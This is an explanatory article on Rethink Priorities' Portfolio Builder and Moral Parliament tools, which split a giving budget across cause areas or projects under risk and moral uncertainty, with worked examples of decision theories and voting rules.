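# Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder and Moral Parliament: tools for dividing a giving budget under moral uncertainty

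## What the two tools are for and which question each answers

The Portfolio Builder and the Moral Parliament are free web tools for deciding how to divide a charitable budget among very different causes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with foundations and non-profits, released both in 2024 as beta versions. In the Portfolio Builder, a donor enters assumptions about how much money can achieve, how often projects fail and how much risk is tolerable, and the tool calculates what percentage of the budget to give to each field. The Moral Parliament is for donors who are unsure which moral view is right. The donor enters how much confidence they have in each of several views and picks a rule for combining them, and the tool divides the money among a list of projects.

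Both tools grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. The Portfolio Builder compares three broad fields of giving, which the movement calls cause areas: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk mitigation, which means lowering the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

### One donor, one budget

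A donor has $100,000 to give and, after studying the options, thinks a malaria charity is the best. Why should any of the money go elsewhere?

There is a reasonable argument for giving the whole budget to one charity. It relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives, the same as a project certain to save five. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* explains that if a donor wants the highest expected value and the first dollar does the most good at the malaria charity, the second dollar seems to belong there too, as does the rest of the budget. Landsburg's *Giving your all* (1997) adds that people who spread their gifts are often after the pleasant feeling of giving. Someone who plans to support the aid agency CARE first and the American Cancer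 Society second would not drop CARE on hearing that a stranger had just given to it. The donor's own first gift fills no more of the need than the stranger's did, so it is no reason to switch either.

The comparison with a share portfolio doesn't help much either. Investors spread their money to protect themselves, but Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* points out that a donor is supposed to be protecting the recipients. It adds that recipients benefit from a good spread of charities across the world, but that it doesn't matter to them whether any one person spreads their donations.

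For somebody giving a few hundred dollars a year to large charities, giving it all to one charity is hard to beat. But the case for doing so assumes that the next dollar does as much good as the last, that risk doesn't matter, and that the donor knows what counts as good. If any of these assumptions is false, there may be a reason to divide the budget.

**Diminishing returns** can be a reason to split a budget even for a donor with no aversion to risk. Suppose a malaria charity does 100 units of good with its first $50,000 but only 60 with the next $50,000, because it reaches the most accessible villages first. A campaign for better conditions for hens does 80 units with its first $50,000. Malaria is the better cause for the first $50,000, but giving it the full $100,000 achieves 160 units, while splitting the money equally achieves 180. This reason matters more as the budget grows.

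**Risk aversion.** Suppose two projects each work half the time, independently, and the full budget would do 200 units of good at either one if it works. Backing a single project leaves a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money evenly cuts that to 25%, while the expected value stays at 100 units. A donor who dislikes the thought of having achieved nothing will prefer the split. Giving What We Can's reply still partly applies, since the failures average out across thousands of donors whatever any one of them does. So this reason matters most to people who care whether their *own* giving makes a difference, though whether they should care is disputed.

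**Moral uncertainty.** A donor could know every fact about hens and malaria and still not know how much a hen's suffering matters. Philosophers describe such doubt with credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and another that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. But they also show that this can waste money. If Jane is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anyone is wrong, an even split funds a fertility programme and a contraception programme that cancel each other out, even though both views rank malaria nets above wasting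 the money. Splitting by credence is only one possible rule, so a donor also has to think about which rule to use.

The Portfolio Builder deals with diminishing returns and risk aversion, and the Moral Parliament deals with moral uncertainty, but they overlap somewhat. The Moral Parliament also has a setting for diminishing returns and treats a person's attitude to risk as part of their moral outlook. Users of the Portfolio Builder who can't settle on one attitude to risk can spread their credence over several.

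### Children, hens and people not yet born

Comparing cause areas requires a common unit. Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A health charity's benefit can then be measured in DALYs averted. To put animals on the same scale, Rethink Priorities applies a moral weight, a number that converts an animal's welfare into human terms. It reflects how likely the animal is to be sentient (to have feelings at all) and how much welfare it is capable of. If a hen were 80% likely to be sentient and had a quarter of a human's capacity for welfare, its weight would be 0.2, and relieving ten hens of a year of misery would count the same as doing so for two people. These figures are illustrative; the team's defaults come from its earlier Moral Weight Project.

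Farmed animals are so numerous that small changes in the moral weight given to each one can reverse a comparison with human health. Future people raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the value of preventing extinction depends almost entirely on how many there would be and whether they count as much as people alive now.

In these tools, a worldview is a set of answers about who matters, what matters, and how much risk to take in pursuing it. In the Moral Parliament, these answers are numbers, mostly from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). Rethink Priorities' version of Kantian ethics, for example, gives humans a 1 and all other animals a 0. Factual beliefs, such as how many shrimp a project would reach, are part of the project's description, not the worldview.

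### From ranking causes to dividing money

The tools build on the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), which Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team began publishing in 2023. The sequence examined two common claims in effective altruism, that donors ought to maximise expected value and that doing so means prioritising existential risk above everything else. Rethink Priorities doubted both. A tiny chance of an enormous payoff can have a higher expected value than a certain but modest benefit, so a donor who strictly maximises expected value may give all the money to helping insects, which are very numerous and possibly sentient, or to improving the far future.

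Different kinds of caution also favor different causes. Someone who mainly fears the worst outcomes has more reason to guard against extinction and to help insects, since trillions of suffering insects would be terrible. Helping humans alive today appeals more to someone who mainly fears wasting their own effort. The team calls this second attitude difference-making risk aversion, and it later became central to the Portfolio Builder. CURVE didn't recommend a particular split between causes.

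It did end with a piece of software, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model. Users enter each uncertain input as a range of values with probabilities, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations to show the spread of results, in the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000. Rethink Priorities found that the best animal welfare work had a much higher expected value than the leading global health work. Work on existential risk had a higher expected value still over the long term, but when the model allowed for a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and settled only after billions of draws.

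The model ranks the options at the current margin, meaning for the next $1,000. As the hen and malaria example shows, a donor dividing $100,000 also needs to know how quickly each option gets worse as it receives more money and how the options work in combination.

The team's answer was the 2024 CRAFT sequence (Charitable Resource Allocation Frameworks and Tools). After an introduction, it presents the Portfolio Builder, discusses whether donors should care about making a difference themselves and whether they may treat very small probabilities as zero, and then presents the Moral Parliament. It closed in July with Rethink Priorities' *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)*. Its stated aim was to take first steps towards "more principled and transparent ways of constructing giving portfolios". The team was comparing its tools with back-of-the-envelope calculations, which many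 people in the movement use to compare charities. Such calculations don't search for the best allocation, seldom allow for more than one moral view, and make it easy to adjust an assumption for one charity and forget to adjust it for the rest.

Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller built both tools. Bob Fischer wrote the introduction to the sequence, and he and Hayley Clatterbuck wrote the post on the Moral Parliament. Clatterbuck, Fischer and Muñoz Morán wrote the posts on the Portfolio Builder and the closing argument. Clatterbuck, Muñoz Morán and Shiller wrote the longer document on the parliament's voting and bargaining rules. Rethink Priorities (2026) has since launched a Cross-Cause Fund. The fund and the related Donor Compass both draw on this research.

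### Where the parliament comes from

The idea of a moral parliament is older than the tool. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford. In his blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described it as a metaphor that "seems to get things roughly right". In this imagined parliament, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness) might donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

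Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the first formal account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% in a view on which pigs count but clams don't, 10% in a view on which all animals count, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. Kira would choose the pork pie by acting on the most likely theory, or the linguine by picking the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But the curry is the only dish that no delegate would strongly oppose, and Newberry and Ord expect a parliament of 100 delegates to settle on it.

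The bargaining depends on a trick that Bostrom had already sketched. If the majority simply won, a bloc with 51 seats could ignore everyone else. So the delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. It makes even ten delegates worth winning over, because they have a 10% chance of getting their way. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of drawing an option that almost nobody wanted.

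The main alternative to a parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring every option under every theory and averaging the scores, weighted by credence. Newberry and Ord object that an extreme theory can dominate this average. Someone with very little credence in the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person might end up basing most of their decisions on it. A parliament gives a theory no extra seats for having higher stakes. But its decisions can be inconsistent. With three equal blocs, a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate votes, which Newberry and Ord accept is a major theoretical defect.

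Rethink Priorities kept the seats in proportion to credence, so a user who is equally confident in two worldviews might give each of them ten delegates. The seats can also stand for the members of a real group. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, lists eight rules for the tool. Proportional chances voting is not among them, and the nearest thing to open negotiation is a formula from bargaining theory. The list does include maximising expected choiceworthiness, which fits the 2021 report's observation that rival approaches can be redescribed as parliaments with different procedures. A user who picks that rule gives up the protection against extreme views, which is not built into the tool.

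### Choosing a tool

| | Portfolio Builder | Moral Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Main doubt | How much good the money does, and how much risk to accept | Which moral view is right |
| Money goes to | Three cause areas | Projects chosen from a list of 19 hypothetical ones |
| The user supplies | A budget, answers to a short quiz about each cause area, an attitude to risk | Projects, worldviews, a number of delegates for each worldview, a rule for combining them |
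| The user gets | A percentage for each cause area, with a score for the whole portfolio | A division of the budget, or a single winning project under some voting rules |

The Portfolio Builder suits a donor who has settled on what matters but is unsure how fast returns diminish or how often projects backfire. The Moral Parliament is more useful to a donor who is undecided about whether shrimp matter morally, or whether preventing extinction matters more than helping people now. The order in which a donor uses the tools can also matter, because the Portfolio Builder typically measures outcomes in DALYs. Any estimate for animal welfare entered there therefore already contains a moral weight, whether or not the user has thought about it.

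According to Fischer's introduction, the tools have some use even for a donor who is convinced that they should maximise expected value. Maximising may be the right standard for judging a decision but not the best method for a fallible person to make one. The donor may also have to reach agreement with people who don't share that commitment.

The introduction describes three limits of both tools. Their recommendations are only as good as the "highly uncertain inputs", they sacrifice some detail for speed, and they assume that nobody else is giving. The last simplification is serious for donors whose budgets are small relative to total funding in the field. If other donors have already funded the cheapest malaria work, the next gift will achieve less per dollar, and a tool that assumes no prior funding will overrate it.

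Rethink Priorities suggests that donors using the Portfolio Builder get around this by entering the budget of the whole community of donors, comparing the resulting split with what that community currently spends, and giving to whatever is furthest below its share. To do this, a donor has to find out where everyone else's money is going.

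## Using the Portfolio Builder: cost curves, chances of failure and attitudes to risk

A user of the Portfolio Builder enters a budget, answers four guiding questions and picks a decision theory (a rule for scoring gambles). The answers set the tool's assumptions about how much good each cause area does with its first $1,000, how fast its returns fall after that, and how likely the money is to achieve nothing or do harm. For finer control, users can enter numbers in the custom settings. The tool then searches for the split of the budget with the highest score and displays it as percentages, along with the total score and the score per $1,000. Users can also enter their own split and see its score under each decision theory.

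### From dollars to outcomes

The tool draws each cause area's cost curve with an isoelastic function, in which a single parameter sets how quickly returns diminish. In the standard form, once a cause has received x dollars, the value of one more is

marginal value = k / x^η

where k is the scale and η (eta) is the speed of the decline. If η is zero, every dollar does as much good as the last. If it is negative, returns increase, as they might in a field that gets more effective as it grows. Users can pick a default curve, an optimistic one that flattens slowly or a pessimistic one that flattens fast. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, uses the same family of curves in its own spreadsheet for comparing causes.

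Suppose η is ½, so that marginal value is k/√x, and k is 2 for one cause and 1 for another. A donor who maximises expected value (EV) should give each dollar to the cause where it does more good, until the next dollar would do equal good at either. If x goes to the better cause and y to the other, that happens when 2/√x = 1/√y, or x = 4y, so the better cause gets 80% and the other gets 20%. On a budget of 100, this split produces 44.7 units of value, against 40 for giving everything to the better cause. With constant returns, the next dollar would always do twice as much good at the better cause, so that cause would get the whole budget.

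The split depends heavily on η. With the same two-to-one advantage, the better cause gets 67% of the budget if η is 1 and 94% if η is ¼. Few donors could say with confidence which of those two values of η describes animal welfare.

The tool also allows for spending that achieves nothing or does harm. By default, it spreads the possible outcomes of any level of spending over three bell curves: success, centred on a positive value; futility, centred on zero; and backfire, centred on a negative value. Rethink Priorities' example of futility is helping animals that turn out not to be sentient, and its example of backfire is starting an AI research institute that accidentally draws attention to dangerous capabilities. The quiz answers set the size and position of the three peaks. Advanced users can choose from six other models, including a single bell curve.

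### Four ways to score a gamble

Suppose project A has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Project B has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, an 89% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. The expected value is 70 units for A and 90 for B (100 from success minus 10 from backfire), so someone who maximises expected value picks B.

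**DMREU**, or difference-making risk-weighted expected utility, reverses that. Laura Duffy and Hayley Clatterbuck developed it for Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by adapting a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak published in 2013. Buchak's method ranks the outcomes from worst to best. It starts from the worst and adds the gain from each step up, after applying a function r to the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, the formula that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen sets out for Buchak's theory comes to

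x₁ + r(chance of at least x₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(chance of at least x₃) × (x₃ − x₂)

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is EV. In the Portfolio Builder, r raises the probability to a power. Powers above 1 give less weight to better outcomes, and powers below 1 represent someone who enjoys risk. Buchak's theory applies to how the whole world turns out, whereas DMREU applies to the difference the donor's own money makes, so doing nothing counts as zero.

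With a power of 1.54, project A scores 0.7^1.54 × 100, or about 58. Project B scores −1,000 + 0.99^1.54 × 1,000 + 0.1^1.54 × 1,000, or about 13. B's score drops mostly because DMREU treats its 10% chance of success as if it were 2.9%. The fear of doing harm contributes little, since the possible backfire subtracts 15 units instead of 10. A power of only about 1.1 is enough to put A ahead.

Duffy measures risk aversion by asking what chance of success a gamble to save 1,000 people would need before a person preferred it to saving 10 people for certain. Someone who maximises EV needs a 1% chance. A power of 1.54 corresponds to needing about 5%, which Duffy labels moderate. Many people would probably need a higher chance.

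**WLU**, weighted-linear utility theory, gives better outcomes lower weights, and a project's score is the average of its outcomes after applying both probabilities and weights. The tool adapts it from Bottomley and Williamson (2023), and Rethink Priorities kept a version among the risk profiles of its 2026 model. With invented weights of 1 for doing nothing, 0.8 for a gain of 100, 0.4 for a gain of 1,000 and 1.6 for a loss of 1,000, A scores 65 and B scores 25. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand can change WLU's ranking of two projects, because the weights depend on the size of the payoffs, but it would not change DMREU's. At the highest level of WLU risk aversion in Duffy's report, even cage-free campaigns for hens ranked below doing nothing, though they did well in almost every other test.

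**Tails-excluded EV** drops the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a threshold such as 0.5%, and averages the rest. Cutting 1% from each end removes all of project B's chance of backfire but only a tenth of its chance of success, so its score rises to 92. Long shots score lower. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing a million units of good has an EV of 1,000, but it scores zero once the top 0.5% is removed.

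| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| EV | 70 | 90 |
| DMREU, power 1.54 | 58 | 13 |
| WLU, invented weights | 65 | 25 |
| Tails-excluded EV, 1% off each end | 70 | 92 |

Users can compare two portfolios under the same theory, but Rethink Priorities warns against comparing the numbers in a column, because the theories have no common scale. A portfolio that scores 30 million on EV and 18 million on WLU isn't 1.7 times better under EV. Likewise, if B scores 20 units higher than A under EV, and A scores 44 units higher than B under DMREU, the case for A isn't twice as strong. The 44 units already include a discount for risk and can't be converted into units of plain EV.

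A user who spreads credence over several theories also has to choose a method for combining them. The choice matters, as it does for rival moral views in the Moral Parliament, because a plain average would treat the theories' scores as if they shared a scale.

### What the published runs recommend

The team published several example runs of the tool. They chose the inputs by intuition, to show how the tool works, and did not vet them rigorously, so the resulting percentages are not advice.

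One run uses optimistic assumptions about global health and animal welfare. For existential risk projects, it uses pessimistic assumptions about the chances of success and of backfiring, but assumes an enormous payoff if they succeed. Under EV, existential risk takes the whole budget because the amounts at stake are so much larger. The tool's graph for existential risk runs to 250 billion units in each direction, while the graphs for the other two causes run to 20 million. Switching to DMREU with a power of 1.54, and changing nothing else, moves all the money to global health and animal welfare. But when Rethink Priorities made the existential risk payoffs 10 or 100 times larger still, the whole budget went back to existential risk under some risk-averse theories, including tails-excluded EV with a threshold of 0.2%.

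Another set of runs tests how much of this depends on the far future by counting only the next 120 years. At today's population and quality of life, the world would enjoy about 8 billion healthy years annually, or roughly 1 trillion over the period. If $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by three basis points (0.03 of a percentage point), that is worth 300 million DALYs, or 300 per $1,000. If the project has only a 10% chance of achieving this, and a 1% chance of doing the same amount of harm, the expected figure falls to 27 per $1,000. The team considers about 25 plausible.

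| Assumptions | Result under EV |
|---|---|
| Existential risk work reliably averts 300 DALYs per $1,000 | It tends to get the whole budget |
| It has a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of backfire; the other causes have a 70% chance of success and average 22 DALYs per $1,000 | Global health and animal welfare get a share |
| As above, but global health is almost certain to succeed | Global health dominates |
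| As above, but animal welfare averts 1,000 DALYs with its first $1,000 if it succeeds | Animal welfare gets everything |

Under DMREU, most of the money goes to global health and animal welfare. Even that split is favorable to existential risk work, because the runs count lowering the risk as a success in itself. A stricter donor might count the money as making a difference only if it stops a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. For $1 billion, the chance of that is 10% of 0.03%, or 3 in 100,000. At a power of 1.54, DMREU divides the weight of a 10% chance by about 3.5 and that of a 3-in-100,000 chance by about 280.

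Duffy tested both definitions. On the strict one, a little risk aversion made the riskier existential risk projects worse than doing nothing, and a donor who needed a 3% chance in the 1,000-person gamble would have rejected all the existential risk projects in the study. On the other, which treats lowering the risk as valuable in itself, the safer projects remained cost-effective even for donors who were wary of uncertain probabilities. Duffy also tested Buchak's original theory, which gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. The existential risk projects with long-lasting effects ranked highest under that theory, at least for donors who didn't mind uncertain probabilities. The Portfolio Builder's four theories don't include this kind of caution, so its tendency to move money away from existential risk when users become more risk-averse is partly a result of which theories it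 includes.

Moral weights matter too, though perhaps less than one would expect. With the team's own weights, a highly successful animal welfare project averts the equivalent of about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Much lower weights, which put a hen's capacity for welfare at 1% to 4% of a human's instead of 29%, reduce this to between 20 and 100. The team left out existential risk and compared animal welfare with global health at 22 DALYs per $1,000. Animal welfare got the whole budget at 1,000 DALYs and also at 100. Global health would compete only if a donor's weights put animal welfare near 20.

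The speed of diminishing returns can matter more than any of this. In one run, the team was extremely optimistic about animal welfare and fairly pessimistic about the other two causes, but assumed that the best animal projects had already been done and returns would fall quickly. Animal welfare got almost nothing in that run, but got the entire budget when returns diminished slowly. The team calls the influence of diminishing returns obvious but under-appreciated, and suggests more research on whether it is worthwhile to create new projects in a field that can't absorb more money. Donors may want to ask charities what they would do with another million dollars before spending much time on the moral status of animals.

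### Independence and other donors

The tool assumes that success in one cause area is independent of success in another. If projects tend to fail together, spreading money protects risk-averse users less than the tool calculates. For two projects that each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 25% if they are independent, 37.5% if the correlation between them is 0.5, and 50% if they always succeed or fail together.

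Treating outcomes as independent is a tolerable approximation across health, hen welfare and extinction risk, though a catastrophe that killed everyone would also cut short the benefits of a health programme. The assumption is much less plausible within one field, where two malaria charities might rely on the same insecticide. Rethink Priorities says users can replace the cause areas with their three favourite ventures, but only if they assume the outcomes are uncorrelated, and it urges caution with charities in the same field.

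The tool also doesn't account for what other donors do, which is a particular problem for DMREU. Imagine 10,000 donors, each choosing between a sure 5 units of good and an independent 1% chance of 1,000 units. At a power of 1.54, the gamble scores only 0.8, so every donor takes the sure option and together they do 50,000 units of good. If they had all gambled, about 100 would have succeeded, for a total of around 100,000 units, with very little risk of ending up below 50,000. A donor who cares about the difference the whole community makes should therefore accept more risk than one who cares only about their own gift.

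### Should donors care about making a difference?

Philosophers disagree about whether altruists should be risk-averse. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities. Snowden (2015) argues in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...* that risk aversion is unjustified when the aim is purely altruistic, and that a donor making a single gift should choose one charity.

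The philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues have a more specific objection to the difference-making kind. Suppose a coin toss decides how well the world goes without the donor: 10 units of value on heads, 0 on tails. A safe gift adds 10 either way, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. A risky gift adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the world ends up with 10 or 25. Each result has a 50% chance, so anybody who cares only about how the world turns out should choose the risky gift. But DMREU counts only what the gift adds. At a power of 1.54, the safe gift scores 10 and the risky gift 8.6. Greaves and her colleagues suspect that people with such preferences want their own lives to be meaningful, which isn't the same as wanting the world to be better.

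The CRAFT sequence offers two defences. First, donors usually know far more about what their gift adds than about how much value the world contains, so attending to the difference they make may be a sensible rule of thumb. Second, the coin example requires the risky gift to pay off exactly when things are otherwise going badly, and choosing malaria nets over existential risk probably doesn't involve that. But the team admits that caring about the difference one makes may not often be an effective way to make the world better.

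The other argument is that making a difference could matter in itself. If a funder moves millions from child malnutrition to the welfare of farmed insects, while thinking it only 1% likely that insects are sentient, onlookers may object that the money is almost certainly achieving nothing. They aren't worried about the meaning of their own lives, so this seems to be a real moral intuition. But it can go badly wrong. William MacAskill, another philosopher, describes a person who pushes a paramedic aside to be the one who saves a life. The team suggests valuing *someone* making a difference, no matter who, but that would remove much of an individual donor's reason to spread their gifts.

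Going back to Buchak's original theory and counting the value of the whole world doesn't easily solve the problem, because a risk-averse donor would then behave almost exactly like someone maximising EV. One person's donation is tiny compared with everything else of value, and a risk-averse person has little reason to be cautious about tiny stakes, just as a millionaire needn't worry about a $10 bet.

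### Should donors ignore small chances?

Tails-excluded EV raises a different worry, which Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses at length. In one hypothetical case, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a billion people could each launch a missile with a 1-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course. Together they have about a 63% chance of saving everyone. If each of them ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches. They would also have no preference between that missile and one half as likely to work, even if both were free. Any threshold also looks arbitrary, and it is odd for the rules of good decision-making to change at a particular number.

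The post argues that the threshold isn't arbitrary, because it depends on how fine a distinction the evidence can support. A gambler at a well-regulated casino knows that the chance of the roulette wheel landing on 12 is 1 in 38, but nobody has such a well-founded figure for the chance that a grant will avert an AI catastrophe. If the evidence shows only that a probability lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, any exact figure is close to a guess. Multiplying it by an astronomical payoff makes the donor's choice depend on that guess. The project might also cause a disaster in some equally unlikely way that the donor hasn't thought of.

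This is a good argument against betting everything on a made-up number, but it only partly supports the tool's version of rounding down. Rethink Priorities concludes that whether to round down should depend on the case. When one unlikely disaster stands out and ignoring it would be much worse than overreacting, as with the asteroid, donors should lean towards the higher estimate. The Portfolio Builder instead applies one threshold to everything, and a threshold of 0.5% is 500,000 times higher than 1 in 100 million. Forecasts about existential risk may really be that vague, but a donor would have to believe this before using the setting.

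Rethink Priorities' general reply to such objections is that it offers DMREU and the other theories only as procedures for making choices, not as accounts of what makes a choice rational. This greatly weakens the charge of irrationality. But a procedure should be judged by its results, and the team says it is unclear whether difference-making risk aversion does more good than the alternatives.

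## Using the Moral Parliament: scoring projects by worldview and choosing a voting or bargaining rule

After a user of the Moral Parliament chooses the projects and assigns the delegates, the tool calculates each project's value under each worldview. It then applies one of eight aggregation methods, which are rules for dividing the budget based on those values. Users can change nearly every number, but even with the same numbers, different rules can result in funding for completely different projects.

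### Scoring a project

Worldviews in the tool differ along five dimensions: beneficiaries (humans, mammals and birds, fish, invertebrates), population (those alive now, those who will exist soon, those further in the future), effect type (adding good things or preventing bad ones), value type (pleasure and pain, flourishing, justice and equity) and risk. Every dimension except risk is split into categories. A worldview has a weight for each category, usually between 0 and 1. A project has a share for each category, which is the fraction of its benefits that falls there, so the shares within a dimension add up to 1. Each project also has a scale, which is the amount of good it would do if all its effects got full weight.

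For each dimension except risk, the tool multiplies each share by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies these totals by one another and by the scale.

Suppose a project cleans the water on shrimp farms and has a scale of 1,000. All of its benefits go to invertebrates, half to shrimp alive now and half to shrimp that will exist soon, and they consist entirely of preventing pain. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, might give shrimp a weight of 0.1 and every other relevant category a 1:

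0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1,000 = 100

Another worldview might give shrimp 0.02, animals that don't exist yet 0.5, and pain 0.5, because it also values flourishing. The population total is then 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5:

0.02 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 7.5

The team's Kantian worldview gives animals no weight, so the score is zero however many shrimp the project helps.

Multiplying the totals can give the wrong score for a project with mixed effects. If half of a project's benefits are pain relief for hens and half are fairer treatment of human workers, a Kantian who values only humans and justice should value half of what it does. The tool would multiply the human share (½) by the justice share (½) and get a quarter. Users can avoid this by entering the two effects separately.

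A project's risk settings give the chances that it achieves nothing, does harm, or achieves some multiple of its scale, and a risk-averse worldview puts extra weight on the bad outcomes. In 2024, scale meant the value of a project if it succeeded, but Clatterbuck and colleagues now define it as the project's expected value. A project with a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and otherwise no effect, has a scale of 1,000 on the old definition and 100 on the new one, so copying the old figure into a newer version would overrate the project tenfold.

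This way of scoring suits some moral views better than others. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, may care more about whether an action is permissible than about how much value it creates. In the tool, a rights violation can only lower a project's score, and a large enough scale could make up for it. Rethink Priorities admits that some of its worldviews may not fit the tool and that deontologists might behave differently in a parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues agree that absolute prohibitions shouldn't be "simple utility subtractions", but they see promising ways to express deontology in terms of utility and think the tool's dimensions could be redesigned. For now, the tool's Kantian is more like a donor who cares about justice than one who refuses to do certain things. That probably matters little for most charities, which don't violate anyone's rights.

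### Eight rules and one budget

Imagine a donor with 40% credence in worldview A, 35% in B and 25% in C, who gives them 40, 35 and 25 delegates. The donor is choosing between preventing pandemics, helping shrimp and treating tuberculosis. These are the invented scores for spending the whole budget on one project:

| | Pandemics | Shrimp | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B (35%) | 0 | 100 | 5 |
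| C (25%) | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Assume constant returns, so that half the budget earns half the score. The tool's default is diminishing returns.

| Method | How it decides | Pandemics / shrimp / tuberculosis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) | Picks the allocation with the highest average score, weighted by delegates | 0 / 100 / 0 |
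| Maximin | Picks the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview | 39 / 3 / 58 |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve every allocation that scores above a threshold, and the one with the most approvals wins | Depends on the threshold |
| Borda voting | Delegates rank the projects, higher ranks earn more points, and the project with the most points wins | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Ranked choice voting | The project with the fewest first-choice votes drops out and its votes move to the next choice, until one project has a majority | 100 / 0 / 0 |
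| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share of the budget as it likes | 40 / 35 / 25 |
| Nash bargaining | Picks the allocation with the highest product of the worldviews' gains, weighted by delegates | 26 / 33 / 41 |

MEC chooses shrimp because its average score is 35 (35% of 100), compared with 5.85 for tuberculosis and 4.25 for pandemics. Borda, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives tuberculosis 125 points, pandemics 105 and shrimp 70. Tuberculosis wins because it is nobody's last choice. Under ranked choice, tuberculosis drops out first because it has the fewest first-choice votes. C's delegates then move to pandemics, which beats shrimp by 65 votes to 35.

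Maximin brings all three worldviews to the same score, about 6.2. The number of delegates each has doesn't affect the result, so a worldview in which the donor has 1% credence counts as much as one with 98%.

My Favorite Theory has the opposite problem, because only the largest bloc matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the result also depends on how the donor counts theories. If this donor split A into two almost identical worldviews with 20 delegates each, B would become the favourite and all the money would go to shrimp, even though the donor's beliefs had hardly changed. When the largest blocs tie, the method gives no answer.

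**Approval voting** depends on a threshold that the user can change, and no threshold is obviously right. If delegates approve any allocation that scores at least 4, they all approve giving everything to tuberculosis, but they also all approve many mixed allocations, so the tie-breaking rule decides. If the threshold is 7, the most approval any allocation can get is 75% of the delegates. Giving 90% to pandemics and 10% to shrimp reaches that level by satisfying A and B, and tuberculosis receives nothing. The winner may not be very popular. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues about a local government's COVID-19 spending, only half of the voters approved the winning allocation.

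### Can donors compare scores between moral theories?

Shrimp win under MEC because B's scores go up to 100, while the other worldviews' scores go up to only 10. Suppose the donor divides all of B's scores by ten, making them 0, 10 and 0.5. B's preferences stay the same, including how strongly it prefers shrimp to tuberculosis. But the average for shrimp falls to 3.5, and MEC now gives everything to tuberculosis, which averages 4.275 against 4.25 for pandemics.

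Maximin's allocation moves in the opposite direction, with the share for shrimp rising from 3% to 38%, because B now needs far more money to reach the same score as the others. In general, larger numbers give a worldview more influence under MEC and less under maximin.

There may be no fact about whether B's best project should score 10 or 100. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging such scores to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. If only happiness has value under one theory and only virtue has value under another, neither theory contains an exchange rate between the two. The paper describes several proposed solutions. One is to find something that is valuable under both theories and use it to match their units. Another is to rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for all of them. Dividing B's scores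 by ten does this, since each worldview's best project then scores 10 and its worst scores 0.

Ranked choice and Borda avoid the problem by using only the order of the projects, but this loses a lot of information. The same paper gives the example of choosing between giving $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. A ranking can't show that the second option is only slightly worse than the first, while the third is much worse than the second.

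The Moral Parliament gives MEC a common scale by using the same 0-to-1 weights for every worldview. A utilitarian who gives everything a 1 values every project at its full scale. Someone who gives many things a 0.5 has much lower scores and so less influence on the average, even though they may care just as strongly about doing the right thing. A donor who chooses MEC assumes that a weight of 1 means the same in every worldview, and should check that they believe this.

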